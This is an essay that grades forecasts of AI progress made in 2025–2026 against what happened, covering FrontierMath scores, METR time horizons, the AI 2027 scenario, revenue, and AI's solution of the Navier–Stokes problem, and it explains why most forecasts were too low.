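| Cotra, January 2026 | 50% time horizon: 24 hours at the end of 2026 | 27 hours in November, on new tasks | Just under 20 or nearly 50 hours |
| Cotra, March 2026 | The same: over 100 hours | 27 hours in November, on new tasks | 35 or 78 hours |
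| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | 80% time horizon: 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May | 3.4 or 6.4 hours |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Under 4% chance that AI is making progress at least 1.7 times as fast by November | 1.7 times, going by METR's estimates | None |

The trends were calculated afterwards, most of them from just two data points, so they show only roughly what was available to a forecaster.

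### From 19% to 94% on FrontierMath

When the LEAP experts made their first forecasts, the best score on FrontierMath was 19%. The median expert predicted 31% for the end of 2025, with a middle range from 23% to 41%. The result fell just inside the top of that range, so the forecast was respectable. The longer-range forecasts were much too low. By September 2026 the best score was 94%, above the experts' medians for the end of 2027 (55%) and the end of 2030 (75%), and even above their 75th percentile for 2030 (93%). Members of the public expected 50% in 2030.

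Todd, who sat on the panel, gives his own forecasts as 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030, and says he was more bullish than most. The 2026 date may be wrong, because the panel's published question covered only the ends of 2025, 2027 and 2030. Todd was off by eight points if the 32% was for 2025, and by more than sixty if it was for 2026.

Neither simple line was accurate for both dates. The straight line through the percentages did well for the end of 2025 but gave only 50% for September 2026. The log-odds line was far too high for 2025 but gave 98% for September 2026, close to the actual score. Its slope depends heavily on a starting score of 1%, which is about three right answers on a test of a few hundred problems. Both lines were well above the experts' median for 2027, so the experts can't just have been extending the percentages in a straight line. They must also have expected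 progress to slow, and some wrote that the fastest gains were over.

The AI Digest respondents, with about half a year's less information, forecast a best FrontierMath score of 40% for the end of 2025, and the actual score was almost exactly that. Some of this accuracy was probably luck, because their survey listed a score of 24% for OpenAI's model o3, while the best score in Epoch AI's own tests the following April was 19%. A crowd of 15 people on the forecasting site Metaculus expected 66% (*What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025*, 2024). The AI Digest respondents were also close on a set of open-ended machine-learning problems, but they were too high by 7 points on software repairs, and too low by 13 points on computer use and 20 on cybersecurity. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 did no better on these questions than those who expected it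 later.

In October 2025, the best single score on FrontierMath was 29%, but Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported that models had between them solved 57% of the problems at least once. A model that could reliably solve all of those problems would have beaten the panel's median forecast for the end of 2027.

Scores on LiveCodeBench Pro also rose faster than forecast. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% almost as soon as the survey closed, and Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 even higher, at 53%. But GPT-5.2 got its 33% by solving five of fifteen problems, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 12% to 62%. The four leading models before it had solved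 one problem each, covering three different problems, so only two of GPT-5.2's five were new.

### Time horizons and a revision that may have gone too far

The LEAP experts' 2026 forecast for time horizons closely resembles the old trend. When the survey opened in April, the 80% horizon (the length of task a model completes four times out of five) was 1.5 hours. If it doubled every seven months, as in the old trend, it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of December, which is also what the median expert predicted. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Claude Mythos while the survey was running. Todd had forecast six hours, close to what the faster trend implies.

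The same experts gave 2030 as the median date for an eight-hour horizon at 80% success. Superforecasters gave 2028 and the public 2037. Even at the old pace, a horizon of 1.5 hours would grow to eight in about 17 months, or by the autumn of 2027. So the experts matched the old trend for the next eight months and then expected much slower growth, though there was no slowdown in the data.

In March, Cotra replaced her January median forecast of 24 hours for the year-end time horizon with a guess of over 100 hours, because of results from Claude Opus 4.6. The model had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least once, though only four of them reliably, and other AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler. If METR's November figure of 27 hours keeps doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon will be about 35 hours at the end of the year, which is within her January range of 15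 to 40 hours and about a third of her revised figure.

The forecast she disowned may therefore turn out to be the better one, in which case she overcorrected after a surprise. The comparison is imperfect because METR had changed its tasks by November, but the March figure was also above both simple trends from Opus 4.6.

Cotra had also made ten predictions about particular tasks, giving five an 80% chance of happening in 2026 and five a 20% chance. If she is well calibrated, about four of the first group and one of the second should happen. In August she scored them in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). AI had clearly done two of the likelier tasks, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at that year's Mathematical Olympiad. She thought it had probably managed a third, a simple visual novel, and was on course for a fourth, a coherent four-minute video.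 Of the less likely five, AI had met only the one about a publishable mathematics paper, and only in spirit, because its writing was still poor. It was not close to planning a wedding for 100 guests. These results are about what a calibrated forecaster would expect for the whole year, and four and a half months remained. Cotra estimated that the milestones were arriving 30 to 50% faster than she had expected.

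### *AI 2027*, behind schedule and then ahead

*AI 2027* made dated predictions about revenue, benchmark scores and much else, so it is unusually easy to check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the quantities they could measure had moved at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. For example, the scenario had OpenAI's valuation rising from $300 billion to $500 billion in about two months, but the rise took about six, a third of the predicted pace. In July they revised the overall figure to about 75%.

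The grade depends heavily on how it is calculated. A plain average over individual predictions already gave 75% in February. METR's 80% time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as a central path from the group's model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on the group's published chart, which contained an error. Revenue was higher than the scenario predicted. OpenAI was earning about $20 billion a year at the end of 2025, against a forecast of $18 billion, and Todd puts Anthropic at around $65 billion in September 2026, when the scenario had the largest company at $38 billion. *AI 2027* described the course its authors thought most likely, but their median dates were later, so some lag behind the scenario was to be expected.

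In November the same group was surprised in the opposite direction. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's assessment of Anthropic to calculate that AI's help alone had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical level, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In February the group had judged the speed-up from AI to be behind schedule. Less than three months before the November update, even in its most aggressive forecast, the group had put the chance of so large an effect at under 4%.

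All the contributors now think that in 2027 AI will probably reach the point where a company would do better with AI researchers and no people than with the best human researchers and no AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The contributors proposed several explanations for their model's failure but settled on none. The failure may be smaller than it looks, because even Anthropic's overall speed-up is only about 1.3 times at the low end of METR's range.

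### Mathematics

Forecasts about unsolved mathematics missed by the most. The Millennium Prize problems are seven questions that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000, and by mid-2025 mathematicians had solved one. AI Impacts surveyed over 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024 (its *FAQ* describes the method). Todd reports that their median date for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054. AI solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow equations, in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems.

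Medians from this survey had moved a lot before. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that the median date for human-level AI moved 13 years closer between two rounds held a year apart. The LEAP experts, answering a slightly broader question in 2025, were less pessimistic. They gave a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, which implies even odds by around 2038. Their forecasts for 2027 varied widely, with a quarter of them giving 3% or less and a tenth giving at least 44%. Todd gave 7% for the same date.

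One miss at 10% doesn't show that the panel was badly calibrated. Some panellists may also have been forecasting when the institute would pay out the prize instead of when AI would find a proof, since they pointed out that the rules require a wait of at least two years after publication.

Outsiders had no direct trend to extend when forecasting AI's 2026 results on unsolved math problems. FrontierMath scores were rising fast, but its problems have known answers. Epoch AI's benchmark of unsolved problems dates only from January 27, 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. On May 1 its index showed at most one AI solution, as Metaculus' *How many problems solved by AI will the official FrontierMath Open Problems* records. Anyone extending that series in the spring would have expected very few solutions by September. Results began to appear in large numbers over the summer, and Epoch AI's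 *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* observes that the most impressive came from inside AI companies, which disclosed little about how they got them.

Forecasters could have extrapolated indirectly from METR's time horizons. In March 2025 the best 50% time horizon was about an hour. Suppose a Millennium problem takes ten years of skilled work, or 20,000 hours. The horizon would have to double about 14 times to reach that length, which would happen by the end of 2029 if it doubled every four months, or by mid-2033 if it doubled every seven. Making the problem ten times as long adds only one or two years. This estimate is crude because METR's tasks are mostly software and nobody had shown that the trend applied to research mathematics. It also misses 2026, but by three to seven years, compared with 28 for the survey's median.

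A few people expected a result this soon. Todd credits Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, with predicting it in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said that his company was close to solving a Millennium problem with a team of mathematicians, and that the result would come within a year or a year and a half. Murphy and colleagues report that the problem was Navier–Stokes. The solution came from OpenAI 20 months after his remark, so Hassabis was nearly right about the date but wrong about the company. LEAP panellists with high forecasts often cited his remark as strong evidence. Those with low forecasts mostly ignored it or discounted it as company talk. One of them cited the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything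 serious to these problems.

### Why the forecasts were too low

Some of the error came from extrapolating benchmark scores in percentage points. Todd says he hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. A LEAP panellist likewise reasoned from gains of about five points every couple of months, although they expected the gains to grow towards the middle of the scale. Forecasters could have avoided this mistake, since the S-shape of benchmark scores was well known. But extrapolating in log-odds, the better method, could also be wrong by a lot when the early scores were close to zero, as the log-odds line for the end of 2025 shows.

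Expecting a return to the older, slower trend caused more lasting errors. Todd often put his forecasts halfway between the old slope and the new one. This was reasonable in early 2025, when only a handful of models supported the faster trend. Expecting the slower trend was much harder to defend by April 2026, three months after results from METR's larger task set had supported the faster rate, but the LEAP median still followed the old trend. Of all the misses, this one can most fairly be called bad forecasting. The revenue forecasts went wrong in a similar way. Many AI Digest respondents assumed that the companies' revenue would double or triple in 2025, but it grew nearly fivefold.

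Todd also expected a wider gap between answering difficult questions with known answers and making discoveries. AI went from Olympiad gold to solving Navier–Stokes in 14 months, and its FrontierMath score had reached 94% by the month it did so. Mathematicians on the LEAP panel had argued well for a wide gap. One wrote that an Olympiad problem can be solved with known techniques in an afternoon, while a Millennium problem can take up a whole career. That is true, but it doesn't establish how many years AI would need to get from one to the other. Nobody in 2025 had data on that, so it was a mistake to be confident that the gap would be long.

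Finally, no published trend covered the Millennium problem or the speed-up in AI research that surprised the AI Futures Project. People outside the companies seem to have had no way to forecast the date of either at the time. But forecasters without a trend can still avoid giving a very low probability. One in ten LEAP experts gave 44% or more for 2027, having seen the same public evidence as everyone else.

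Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* looks back at a 2022 tournament. Superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that AI went on to make on four benchmarks, and experts in the field gave 24.6%. But the tournament's forecasters were too optimistic about green hydrogen, which they expected to cost $4.50 a kilogram by 2024 and which actually cost $7.50. General caution about technology therefore doesn't explain the pattern of underestimating AI.

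All these misses come from one short period when AI progress sped up. If progress had slowed in 2025, forecasters with the same habits might have scored well.

### Where forecasters expected too much

Leaders of AI companies have tended to predict advances too early. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they predicted would take six months took six to 18 months. That makes their forecasts more useful than their reputation suggests, as long as one allows for the delay. Their boldest claim, that AI will match or surpass people in general sometime between 2026 and 2029, is still unresolved.

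Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted that GDP and employment would have changed little by now. AI assisted 5.7% of work in the United States at the end of 2025, slightly more than the 4% the LEAP experts had forecast. Superforecasters expected the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but it had passed $100 billion by July. Todd's revenue forecast of $225 billion across the leading developers may prove too high.

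The AI Digest respondents forecast AI's effects less accurately than its test scores. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological advance as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. They also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings in 2025. The median respondent gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for biological and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three. Those probabilities give a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time, though three questions are too few to prove much.

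Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, thinks the best-known forecasters of AI have done well on technical questions and poorly on politics and culture. The main example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, which Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. He foresaw chatbots, models that reason by writing notes to themselves, AI agents, and the approximate size of the largest training run of 2024. He also expected a flood of AI propaganda and an internet divided into ideological camps, neither of which happened as he described. In *AI 2027*, China merges its AI efforts by mid-2026, but in reality DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another.

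The 2021 essay's correct technical predictions reached up to five years ahead, which is impressive and well beyond the year or two that Yudkowsky allowed for confident timing. But Kokotajlo is famous partly because he was right, and two scenarios from one forecaster can't show how well people in general would do. The successes and failures may also differ in whether forecasters had a series of past measurements to extend, rather than in whether the events were technical. Forecasters missed Navier–Stokes and the speed-up in AI research, which were both technical events, and nobody had such a series for either of them or for Chinese industrial policy.
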